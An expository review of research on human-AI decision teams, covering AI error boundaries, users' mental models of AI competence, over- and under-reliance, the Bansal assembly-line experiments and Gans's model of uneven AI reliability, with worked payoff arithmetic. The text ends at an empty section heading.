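# Predictable error boundaries and users' mental models of AI competence

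## Accuracy, error boundaries and mental models

Many AI systems give advice that a person can accept or reject. The value of that advice depends on how often it is right and on whether the person can tell beforehand which cases the system will get wrong. The usual example is a doctor who decides which patients to enrol in a follow-up programme when they leave hospital. The programme is costly but makes readmission less likely. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) helps her by predicting which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. In the version in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the classifier is 95% accurate.

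From that figure the doctor can expect about fifty wrong predictions in a thousand patients, but she cannot tell which fifty. If she rechecks fifty charts at random, she will find two or three of the errors. Suppose she then learns that the errors all fall on young patients with low blood pressure, a pattern *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal et al., 2019) uses as an illustration. She can now spend her time on that group and accept the advice on everyone else, although the classifier is no more accurate than before. In the original example, the doctor learns where the advice is safe. After a year she finds that she can accept it for elderly patients, which remains true until the classifier is updated.

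### The terms, in the doctor's case

The error boundary separates the inputs a system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* defines it as a function f, which takes an input x and the model's output h(x) and returns "true" if the output is the correct action and "false" otherwise. It differs from the classifier's decision boundary, which separates the patients it predicts will return from those it predicts will not. Real error boundaries are fuzzier than the one in the tidy case above, where the doctor would not even need to examine the young patients with low blood pressure, because with only two options, advice that is always wrong reveals the right answer.

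A mental model of competence is the user's belief about which inputs the system will get right. Bansal and colleagues write it as a second function, m, from the features the person can see to "true" or "false". The person and the system may see different features. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which the electronic record does not show, while the classifier may use recent test results that she has not looked at. Two patients who look identical to her can then fall on opposite sides of the error boundary, and experience will not help her tell them apart. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the output of a large language model can also be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. For such systems, a boundary between "true" and "false" is a simplification.

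Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The doctor trusts the classifier if she expects it to help her get the right patients into the programme. Reliance is a behaviour, such as enrolling a patient because the classifier recommended it. Lee and See distinguished the two with a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, the doctor's mental model is a belief that shapes her trust.

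Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of a system. A doctor may trust the classifier but ignore it because opening the software takes too long, and a colleague may distrust it but follow it because she has twenty patients to discharge before noon. Questionnaires about attitudes do not predict behaviour very well either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, the reverse of what the scale would suggest. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the evidence on experts like the doctor is thin. In the original papers, Bansal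 and colleagues use "trust" for both the mental model and the act of accepting advice.

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong. The doctor does this when she sends a young patient home without the programme on the classifier's advice and he is back within two weeks. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing output that is right, as when she works through an elderly patient's chart from scratch and arrives at the classifier's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The paper cites this gap as evidence that under-reliance is the larger problem, but the two percentages have different denominators, so the comparison is loose. The over-reliance measure also covers only people who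 started with a correct answer, so it would exclude a doctor who looks at the prediction before forming her own view.

Team performance is how well the person and the AI do together, counting errors and the cost of checking. Bansal and colleagues define it as the sum of rewards over repeated decisions. Each time, the AI recommends an action, the person decides, and the reward depends on her decision, the best decision available, and costs such as her time.

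If checking the AI's advice takes time or effort, it is not obvious that the doctor should aim for zero over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* gives 0% as the optimal rate for both kinds of error, which is right only if telling good advice from bad takes no time or effort. If the classifier is very accurate and its mistakes do little harm, her best policy may be to accept all its advice. Raees and Papangelis would not count that as appropriate reliance, because the definition they adopt requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Their standard is better for testing whether the doctor knows the error boundary, but team performance seems the better guide to how she should spend her time.

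### Knowing how a system works and knowing when it fails

Research on interfaces often divides mental models into functional ones, about what a system does and how to use it, and structural ones, about how it works inside. A mental model of competence, which concerns when the system is right or wrong, does not quite fit either category. Bansal and colleagues separate the question "How does the system work?" from "When does the system err?" and study only the second. A doctor might accurately describe how developers trained a classifier on old records without knowing that it errs on young patients, while a nurse who could not explain what a classifier is may have noticed those errors months ago.

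An experiment in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that knowing how an AI system works does not bring knowledge of when it errs. The researchers asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generates suggestions, and did better on questions about its workings. The researchers set up the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake. Those who watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions per word and finished with more errors in their letters, a moderate difference (0.67 standard deviations).

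The result is fragile. A pilot with eight people found the opposite, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The group that saw the long video also had a smaller share of native English speakers (42% against 67%), although a check on native language did not explain the difference in results. More importantly, the software chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so there was no error boundary to learn, and only reading each suggestion would have helped. The experiment supports the narrower claim that explaining the mechanism can leave people no more careful, and possibly less.

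Knowing the mechanism can still help. Lee and See distinguish information about performance (what the automation does) from information about process (how it operates), and they expect people to infer one from the other. If the doctor learns that the classifier has no data on whether patients take their medication, she can guess that it will do badly on those who don't. Rismani and colleagues themselves cite work on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding it. The guess still needs testing against what the system does. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a large online study, people who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities, and the researchers concluded that understanding the technology is not enough without analysing its behaviour. This is a correlation, and players may just as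 easily have learned about the AI by winning as won by understanding it.

### Where the question came from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified problems in how people use automation as misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which they linked to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, which they traced mostly to false alarms. They noted that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, and when it is rare enough, most alarms from even a good detector will be false. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it. Misuse and disuse are now called over-reliance and under-reliance.

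Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they offered. Lee and See base their account of appropriate reliance on how well trust matches what the automation can do, which they describe in three ways. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability, so a doctor whose confidence fits a 95% accurate classifier is well calibrated. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, the trust of a doctor with good resolution would also fall a long way. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function, time or situation instead of to the whole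 system.

A doctor can trust a model exactly as much as its 95% accuracy warrants and still be unable to identify any of its wrong predictions. Of Lee and See's three properties of trust, specificity comes closest to what she needs, and a mental model of competence is in effect specificity applied to the individual patient. Lee and See did not take specificity that far. They wrote largely about operators who engage or disengage a machine, and they held that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex to understand completely.

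From 2019 on, research on human-AI teams moved the question to individual inputs. Bansal and colleagues wrote the error boundary as a function, which let them change the pattern of a system's errors while holding its accuracy fixed. They found that systems with the same accuracy can produce different team performance. The idea has spread faster than experiments testing it. As late as July 2026, the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper, noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

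### How researchers find out what users believe

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal for a conference on intelligent interfaces, groups current methods for studying mental models into four families: interviews and open questions; thinking aloud or teaching the system to someone else; comprehension scales and prediction tests; and drawing or card sorting. The list omits bets and delegation choices, which experiments with AI advice rely on heavily.

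Prediction tests fit the definition of a mental model of competence most closely. The researcher shows the doctor a patient, asks whether the classifier will get this one right, and can then compare her answers with the true error boundary. Bets measure the same belief through choices about money. In the game that Bansal and colleagues built, an AI adviser labels objects as defective or not. A player who accepts a correct label earns 4 cents, one who accepts a wrong label loses 16, and one who has the answer computed instead gets nothing. If p is the player's estimate of the chance that the label is correct, accepting has an expected value of 0.04p − 0.16(1 − p) dollars, which is above zero only when p is above 0.8. If she cares only about the average payoff, her choice therefore shows whether her estimate is above or below 80%. A cautious player will sometimes have the answer computed even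 when her estimate is above 80%. Delegation choices, in which a person hands a task to the AI or keeps it, also depend on more than belief, because workload and habit affect them.

Interviews reveal things that tests would not cover, such as a user's private theory of why the system fails. But interviews depend on what people can put into words, so *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for also inferring players' beliefs from records of their play. However, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of chat transcripts, acknowledges that a transcript usually does not show whether the user's mental model changed, since someone who ends a conversation may have got the answer or given up.

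In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Sanchez and two co-authors reviewed 88 studies and found that the choice among these methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. Results from different methods are therefore hard to compare, especially for newer systems. The workshop proposal gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a project's ignore file, and so sends sensitive data to an outside company. Such an agent takes open-ended instructions and acts across files and websites, so researchers must decide what counts as a case before they can run a prediction test.

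The evidence on predictable errors comes from studies with different strengths. Formal models quantify the value of knowing where a system fails, given assumptions about costs. Laboratory games can show cause and effect because the experimenter sets the error boundary, but their tasks are artificial. Comparisons of people's predictions with models' actual failures measure how wrong people's beliefs are, and experiments on telling users about failures test whether those beliefs can be corrected. Field experiments with professionals, including the one on the "jagged frontier" between tasks that AI does well and similar-looking ones that it fails, involve expertise and real work but rarely measure belief. Monitoring experiments show what happens to attention when errors become rare, and update studies show what happens when a boundary that people have learned moves. Logs, surveys and incident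 reports come from actual use, where it is hardest to tell what the user was thinking.

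## Theory: what it is worth to know where an AI fails

### When to accept the AI's answer

Whether a user should accept an AI's answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much she would lose if it were wrong. Suppose she gains b from accepting a right answer, loses c from accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 if she does the task herself. If p is the chance that the answer is right, accepting it is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero when p is greater than c/(b + c). In the game that Bansal and colleagues built, b is 4 cents and c is 16, so the threshold is 80%. It would be 50% if c were equal to b, and about 99% if c were a hundred times b.

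Outside the game, doing the task oneself is rarely worth exactly 0. A doctor who works through a chart spends time on it and sometimes makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) give a rule for this case in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* If she is right with probability a when working alone, and the effort costs her k, she should accept the AI's answer when its probability of being right, p, is at least a − k/(b + c). With the game's payoffs, a doctor who is right 95% of the time and whose effort costs 2 cents should accept any answer that is at least 85% likely to be right. If her effort costs 5 cents, the threshold falls to 70%. When the effort exactly cancels what she would earn by working alone, the threshold is c/(b + c) again.

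Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time in the game with its original payoffs. If the player can see no pattern in its errors, every answer is 80% likely to be right, and accepting earns her an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as having no AI. If all the errors fall in a fifth of the cases, and she can recognise those cases, she accepts the AI's answers only in the other four fifths, where it is always right, and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round.

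Now suppose the boundary is fuzzy: the AI is wrong on 60% of the cases in the bad fifth and on 10% of the rest, so it is still right 80% of the time overall. The player should still compute the answer herself in the bad fifth. Elsewhere, each answer she accepts is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents on average, or 1.6 cents a round over all cases. Knowing the pattern is therefore worth half as much as it was with a sharp boundary.

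A user who knows the clean error boundary of an 80% accurate AI earns 3.2 cents a round. If she could not guess the AI's errors, it would need to be 96% accurate to earn her the same amount, so learning the boundary is worth as much to her as cutting the error rate from 20% to 4%.

With these payoffs, it is better to distrust the AI too much than too little. The AI is wrong in a fifth of rounds. If the player recognises only half of these, she accepts wrong answers in a tenth of all rounds, and her earnings drop from 3.2 cents to 1.6. If she avoids all of them and also another fifth where the AI is right, she still earns 2.4.

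The example favours predictability. Perfect knowledge of the boundary is worth either what the AI's right answers would earn or what its wrong answers would cost, whichever is smaller. At 80% accuracy both amounts are 3.2 cents, and the value is at its highest. At 96% accuracy it falls to 0.64 cents, because the user can accept everything and lose little. At 50% it is 2 cents, because there are fewer right answers to pick out. Error boundaries can still matter as AI improves. If people respond to a 99% accurate system by giving it tasks on which a mistake costs 99 times what a right answer earns, the two amounts are equal again.

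### Gans's model of uneven reliability

In the example, the user either knows which fifth is bad or doesn't. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) analyzes what happens when reliability varies from task to task and the user has to find out where it is high. He treats the decision to use AI as a problem of missing information.

He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. The correct answer varies randomly along the line (as a Brownian motion), so the further apart two tasks are, the less the answer to one reveals about the other. The AI has the exact answer at scattered "knowledge points". For a task between two of these points, it guesses by drawing a straight line between the two known answers. At distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X.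 This is zero at either end and highest in the middle, where it is X/4. The average over the gap is X/6, so it increases with the length of the gap.

Gans compares knowledge points to the pylons of a bridge. Spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span she is on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When knowledge points fall at random with an average density of λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ.

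Using the AI is worth 1 − (squared error)/q to the user, and not using it is worth 0. Here q is her tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. If she cannot see where the gaps are, she has to base her decision on the average squared error, which is 2/λ divided by 6, or 1/(3λ). She should adopt the AI only if q is at least that large. On the bridge, if q is 1, she can tolerate an average span of 6 metres. An engineer who reports an average of 5 metres would lead her to cross, but the average span she meets is 6.8 metres, so the trip is worth 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13.

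A user who can see the pylons does better. If she crosses only the short spans, she earns 0.2 × (1 − 2/6), or about 0.13. She can also use roughly the first and last 1.2 metres of each long span, where the error is still small enough. Gans shows that seeing local reliability in this way has positive value however poor the AI is on average. By his formulas for randomly scattered points, at the threshold where adopting the AI blind is worth nothing, a user who sees the error on every task hands over about six tasks in ten and earns about a third of what she would earn with a flawless AI. As in the game, knowing where the AI fails is worth most when the AI is just about good enough to use without knowing.

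Adding knowledge points lowers the error without making it more even. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. The placement of new points also matters. One extra pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the span under the walker's feet averages 3.6 metres. If the pylon goes in the middle of the 2-metre span instead, that average is 6.6 metres. A benchmark that tested each span once would score the two improvements equally, since the average span is 3.3 metres either way. Gans argues that companies can adopt AI because of such benchmarks while the employees who use it lose by relying on it.

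### Learning where the gaps are

Users rarely see where the AI is reliable, so they have to learn this by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans models this learning with Gaussian process regression, a method for estimating an unknown curve from noisy samples by assuming that nearby points have similar values. The user learns more slowly the more ways her tasks can differ, so she learns faster in a narrow workflow with fixed templates than if her questions could be about anything. Gans's limit on her remaining uncertainty also assumes that she deliberately tests the tasks she is least sure about, which people with something at stake may not be willing to do.

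A cautious user hands over a task only if even a pessimistic estimate of the error is acceptable, so she gets feedback only on tasks she already trusts the AI with. Suppose a new version is much better at tasks she avoids, and these are so unlike anything she has tried that she draws no conclusions about them from her experience. Gans proves that her beliefs and choices will be the same as if the AI had not improved, until she tries something outside her usual range. If she never does, the improvement is worth nothing to her. He calls this the abstention trap. Improvements close to the tasks she already hands over can get her out of it, because a surprisingly good result makes her more optimistic about similar tasks.

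The trap arises only if the user sees no AI output on the tasks she keeps for herself. The doctor gets a prediction for every patient, so she can keep comparing it with her own judgement even if she always overrules it for young patients with low blood pressure. A lawyer who has stopped asking a chatbot about tax law no longer sees answers she could compare with her own.

The model rests on many other simplifications. It assumes that tasks differ along one dimension, that knowledge is on average equally dense everywhere, and that the AI always makes the best guess its knowledge allows. It also assumes that loss is proportional to the squared error and that doing without the AI is worth the same on every task. In the analysis of the trap, a new version is never worse than the old one on any task. However, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) shows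 that an update that raises accuracy can introduce errors on cases the old version got right.

The assumption I would question first is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line.

If people mostly bring the kinds of tasks that are common in the training data, those tasks will fall in short gaps more often than long ones, and people's experience could be better than the average gap suggests. Gans accepts that the same AI can look better or worse depending on how an evaluation samples tasks. He explains why average scores can mislead users, but he does not fit his model to data or estimate how much they do.

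### Training an AI for the team

So far the question has been how a user should use a fixed AI. In their 2020 paper, Bansal and colleagues also ask whether developers should train the AI differently if they know how people will use it. They assume a user who sees the AI's confidence in each answer, takes it at face value and applies the threshold rule. Below the threshold she does the task herself, so the AI's accuracy there doesn't affect the result.

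The usual training objective, log-loss, penalises a classifier on every case, including those the user would check anyway, according to how little probability it gave to the right answer. The researchers replaced it with the team's expected payoff, which is flat below the user's threshold for relying on the AI and rises above it in line with the probability given to the right answer. Training can then give up accuracy on cases the user would check and gain confident, correct answers on cases where she will rely on the AI.

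This worked on artificial data that the researchers designed to illustrate the idea. The accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 86% to 69%, but the team's expected payoff rose by 0.10, on a scale where a right answer earns 1. The payoff from actual right and wrong answers rose by 0.06.

The results were much weaker on real data. The researchers trained two types of classifier on each of four data sets, two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. The expected payoff rose in six of the eight comparisons, but the actual payoff fell in all eight. Training can raise the expected payoff without improving any decision, because the expected payoff is higher for a right answer at 99% confidence than for the same answer at 80%, while a user who accepts either one earns the same.

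Some classifiers do seem to work better in a team with a person than the most accurate one does. When the researchers cut each data set down to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual payoff, they found small gains on the hospital and reoffending data (0.005 and 0.007), but slight losses on new cases from the two credit data sets. On one of the credit data sets, training for the team produced a classifier that was uncertain about everything, which leaves every decision to the person. That was reasonable, because the researchers had assumed a person who is always right and whose effort lowers the payoff by 0.5. Her payoff from working alone would be 0.5, compared with 0.487 for the team with the most accurate classifier.

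The paper makes a good case that the most accurate AI is not always the best one to work with, but it does not offer a reliable way to train one that is better to work with. No people took part in the experiments, so it is unclear whether real users would follow the threshold rule. The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case, which leaves out the possibility that the AI is good at exactly the cases the person finds hard.

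### Errors that people share with the AI

Suppose a person working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, and so does the AI. If they fail on the same 20 cases with the same wrong answers, no way of choosing between their answers will get more than 80 right. Knowing the error boundary would save her work, since she could accept the AI's answers on the cases that are easy for both, but it would not correct any of her mistakes. If the AI fails on a different 20, she could get all 100 right by always choosing the better answer. She could also get only 60 right by always choosing the worse one. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* 

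is the title of a 2020 study of AI explanations, whose researchers describe the ideal team as one in which the person's mistakes and the AI's overlap as little as possible.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure how much a person's errors overlap with an AI's as a correlation, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are independent. If both are 80% accurate on a task with two possible answers and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of cases, and in half of those the AI is right and could correct the person. At a correlation of 0.5 they disagree on 16% of cases, and at 1 they never disagree. Guo and colleagues argue that above some level of correlation, no rule for combining the two answers and their stated confidence can beat the better partner, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both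 are unsure.

The exact correlation level is unreliable. Guo and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for partners who are both 80% accurate, but their formula holds only for partners who do little better than chance. At 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, and a correlation cannot be higher than 1. Also, if the partners are equally accurate, the team beats both as long as it picks the right side of their disagreements more than half the time. That is possible at any correlation below 1 if their confidence carries some information about who is right. More overlap in their errors does still leave less to gain.

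Bansal tested AI help on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. The help added least on the book reviews, where the AI's errors overlapped most with people's. On that task 30% of participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law school questions. Bansal offered the overlap as an explanation after seeing the results, and the three tasks differ in other ways too.

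People nevertheless seem to prefer an AI that makes the same kinds of mistakes they do. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran experiments in which 901 participants judged whether someone in a photo was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date. The researchers first measured which cases people found hard, then built equally accurate artificial advisers that erred on the cases people usually get wrong, on the cases people usually get right, or at random. Participants saw 25 cases with feedback and then made 25 more decisions for money.

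Participants rated the advisers with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable, and were more likely to follow their advice when it contradicted their own first answer. The advisers with the opposite errors contradicted people more often, so they changed more decisions overall, and they raised accuracy slightly more. But people rejected more of their good advice, so these advisers fell further short of the improvement they could have produced. The accuracy comparison was exploratory, and the ratings measured how predictable an adviser seemed, which may differ from how well people could predict it.

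An AI's errors can complement a person's and still be easy to predict. If a classifier fails only on young patients with low blood pressure, and the doctor using it finds those patients easy, its errors are simple to describe and different from hers. But she has to learn the pattern, because she would never guess it from her own difficulties. The conflict between predictable and complementary errors is strongest for people who assume that what is hard for them is hard for the AI, an assumption researchers call human projection.

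How much the overlap matters also depends on how much the user knows about the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses a forecaster who can combine her own estimate with an AI's. If she knows exactly how the AI's estimates relate to hers and to the truth, the AI helps whenever it adds information she lacks. If she knows only that its estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth, she can still guarantee an improvement, provided its errors are not positively correlated with hers. She does this by moving her estimate a small distance in the direction of the part of the AI's estimate that she could not have predicted from her own.

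If the errors are positively correlated, she has that guarantee only when the AI is accurate enough, and her own estimates are noisy enough, to make up for the correlation. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions and found positively correlated errors. Prompting the models to focus on factors other people might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A vague belief that the AI is fairly good may therefore not be enough for forecasters to benefit from these models, which gives them more reason to find out where the models go wrong.

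## Laboratory experiments on errors that users can learn to predict

In most of the last section's examples, the user already knew the error boundary. Users of real systems usually have to work it out from the system's successes and mistakes. Bansal and colleagues built their game, with its 4-cent reward and 16-cent penalty, to test whether people can do this and which kinds of boundary make it harder.

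### The assembly-line game

The player works on a virtual assembly line, labelling objects one at a time as defective or not defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends a label for each object. She can accept it or click a "compute" button, which always finds the right label but earns her nothing. She then sees what she has won or lost. She can see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents. Marvin can access all of this information but still makes mistakes, which follow a rule about the features she can see. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

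The correct labels are random, so players don't get better at spotting defective objects with practice. They can only learn when Marvin, the AI, is wrong. In a companion paper, Bansal and colleagues explain that a study in a real workplace might have mostly measured participants' knowledge of the job, and that they could not have controlled the AI's performance there.

The researchers hired 25 players for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Pay averaged about $20 an hour, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out spam. Because some features catch the eye more than others, they gave different players equivalent versions of the same rule, such as red squares for one and blue circles for another.

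At first the workers earned much less than a player who knew the rule would have, mainly because they accepted Marvin's wrong answers, but the gap shrank as they learned over the rounds.

One worker's record shows how this happened. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After an early loss, she apparently learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its labels for small blue ones and lost money on several before she began to override those too. She then mistakenly accepted a label for a small red circle, and after that she made no more mistakes. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

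Bansal and colleagues call a belief like her first one over-fitted, because she blamed three features when two were enough. The opposite mistake is to over-generalise, for example by distrusting Marvin on everything small. They think that after her last slip she put her earlier mistakes together and saw that colour did not matter. Her clicks cannot quite show this, because if the objects came only in red and blue, a worker who had memorised the two kinds of small circle as separate exceptions would have played the same way as one who had understood the rule. A small green circle would have told the two apart. The difference matters for the doctor because her next patient is never an exact copy of an earlier one.

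### Longer rules and more features

Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary more parsimonious when a shorter formula describes it. "Red and square" is one clause with two features, and "red and square, or small and circle" is two such clauses. Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed a two-clause rule. With one-clause rules, they generally earned less when they could see more features.

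A lower score may not mean that workers learned less. If every feature has two equally common values, red squares make up a quarter of all objects, so Marvin is right 75% of the time when it errs only on red squares. Under the two-clause rule, it is wrong on half of the objects. A player who knows the rule perfectly earns 3 cents a round in the first case and 2 cents in the second, so the score drops by a third even with perfect learning.

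The researchers could have prevented this by showing fewer objects that fit the longer rule. Their software has a separate setting for accuracy, and in the companion paper Marvin's accuracy starts at 80%. But they do not report Marvin's accuracy for each condition of this experiment.

Another result suggests that Marvin's accuracy did vary. When the number of visible features was fixed, workers earned more if the clause had more features in it, contrary to what parsimony would predict. The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. But if the features are evenly split, more specific errors are also rarer. A two-feature clause covers a quarter of the objects and a three-feature clause covers an eighth, so Marvin's accuracy would rise from 75% to 87.5%. A player who learned nothing and accepted everything would go from losing 1 cent a round to earning 1.5 cents.

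The longer clause might be easier to learn even at equal accuracy. If there are only three features with two values each, a clause that names all three picks out one of eight kinds of object, and the player can remember it. The number of features in a rule is therefore a poor measure of how hard the rule is to learn. In the companion paper, however, Bansal and colleagues report that workers found boundaries with fewer features easier to learn.

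The arithmetic in the last section supports Bansal and colleagues' claim that equally accurate systems can differ in team performance when players know the error boundary. The parsimony results do not establish the claim for players who have to learn the boundary, because it is unclear how much of the difference in scores came from Marvin being wrong more often.

The result for visible features is more reliable, because adding a feature unrelated to the errors doesn't change Marvin's accuracy but gives the player more possible causes to consider. With three two-valued features there are 12 possible rules that combine two of them, and with six there are 60. The researchers advise developers to weigh how much each feature improves a model's accuracy against how much harder it makes the model for users to understand. That seems sensible, but they changed only what the player could see, so the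 game can't be used to estimate the trade-off.

### Errors that do not follow the rule

In these conditions Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the rule and about no others. Real error boundaries are less exact. The person and the system may have access to different features, a developer may choose a simple model that gets some unusual cases wrong, and the outcome itself may be partly random.

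Bansal and colleagues varied how often Marvin errs on objects inside the rule and on objects outside it. In the clean version, Marvin gets every object inside the rule wrong and every object outside it right. Two other versions lower the error rate inside the rule to 85% and 70% but keep it at zero outside, so every mistake is still on an object inside the rule. In the fourth version, Marvin gets 85% of the objects inside the rule wrong and 15% of those outside it.

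Workers improved in the first three conditions, and by the end 100% chose the best action. In the last condition, the share stayed close to 50% throughout. The table shows these results alongside what a player could earn per round, assuming for illustration that a fifth of the objects fit the rule.

| Error rate outside, inside the rule | Marvin's accuracy | Earnings from accepting everything | Earnings from knowing the rule | Workers' choices |
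|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% | 0 cents | 3.2 cents | improved |
| 0, 0.85 | 83% | 0.6 cents | 3.2 cents | improved |
| 0, 0.7 | 86% | 1.2 cents | 3.2 cents | improved |
| 0.15, 0.85 | 71% | −1.8 cents | 0.8 cents | stayed near 50% |

In the last condition, even a worker who knows the rule has little to gain from accepting Marvin's answers. Outside the rule Marvin is right 85% of the time, and accepting is profitable only above 80%. Each answer accepted there therefore earns an average of 1 cent instead of 4, and a worker who computed everything would miss out on less than a cent a round. Some workers may have failed to learn the boundary, and others may have reasonably decided that accepting answers was not worth the risk, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

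Players probably had enough information to find the rule. A player who saw whether Marvin was right in every round, and knew that its errors mostly followed some two-feature rule, could compare the twelve candidates in a three-feature game. Because an error rate of 85% is easy to tell from one of 15%, a few dozen rounds would normally be enough to identify the right rule. But people do not keep that kind of tally in their heads. The researchers suggest that a scratchpad that recorded errors as they occurred might let users cope with a more complicated boundary.

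Bansal and colleagues also conclude that one-sided randomness makes it harder to trust Marvin, because the (0, 0.7) condition had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers accepted its answer. Some of those rounds may well have involved objects inside the rule, where Marvin was right by chance 30% of the time. Accepting its answer on those objects loses an average of 10 cents, so workers were correct to refuse.

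The two-sided condition is nevertheless the closest to most real uses. A classifier that predicts readmissions will be wrong about some patients of every kind, because a patient's records don't fully determine whether they will be back within a month. If people learn poorly in that condition for any reason, including that learning brings little benefit, the good results from the clean conditions will not carry over to doctors who use such a classifier.

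### What the game leaves out

Workers could score low because they clicked without reading or because they tried hard and never found the rule, and the researchers removed both kinds when they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. Suppose 10 of the 25 workers in a condition never find the rule. Dropping the bottom six leaves 4 failures among 19 workers, which lowers the failure rate from 40% to 21%. The 100% in the clean conditions likewise describes only the workers who remained.

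This cut probably does not create the differences between conditions. If it removed the worst quarter of workers from each condition, it would hide more failures in conditions with harder boundaries, and the true differences would be larger than reported. But the game gives a poor estimate of how many people would learn a given boundary, and with about 19 workers in each condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

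The random labels have more complicated effects. *Navigating AI Errors* says that team performance depends on the AI's accuracy and on the person's ability to detect errors and to understand how the system behaves. The game removes the person's ability to detect errors. A doctor who knows her patient may see that a prediction is wrong even if she has never noticed a pattern in the classifier's errors, so she needs the pattern less than a player does.

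In other ways, learning is easier in the game than at work. The player finds out at once whether Marvin was wrong, while the doctor waits up to 30 days. If she enrols a patient and he stays well, she cannot tell whether the programme helped or the prediction was mistaken. The player also has no prior ideas about which objects are difficult, so she has nothing to unlearn.

Advice from a system with predictable errors can worsen the judgement of people who are able to judge cases themselves. Vicente et al. (2025) asked 86 medical students to classify simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some had advice from a simulated AI whose errors followed a simple rule: it was systematically wrong about one type of case and accurate about all the others. A control group worked alone. The students with advice made more errors than the control group on that type of case, and continued to do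 so in a second phase, when everyone worked without help.

These students seem to have learned the AI's mistake rather than where the AI was wrong. That could not happen with Marvin, because its labels are random and so contain no wrong idea about defects for a player to pick up. Players also lose 16 cents each time they accept a wrong recommendation, which alerts them to the error. A consistent error may be easy to predict with that feedback, but without it, people can mistake the error for a fact about the disease because it is so consistent.

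### Expecting one level of skill

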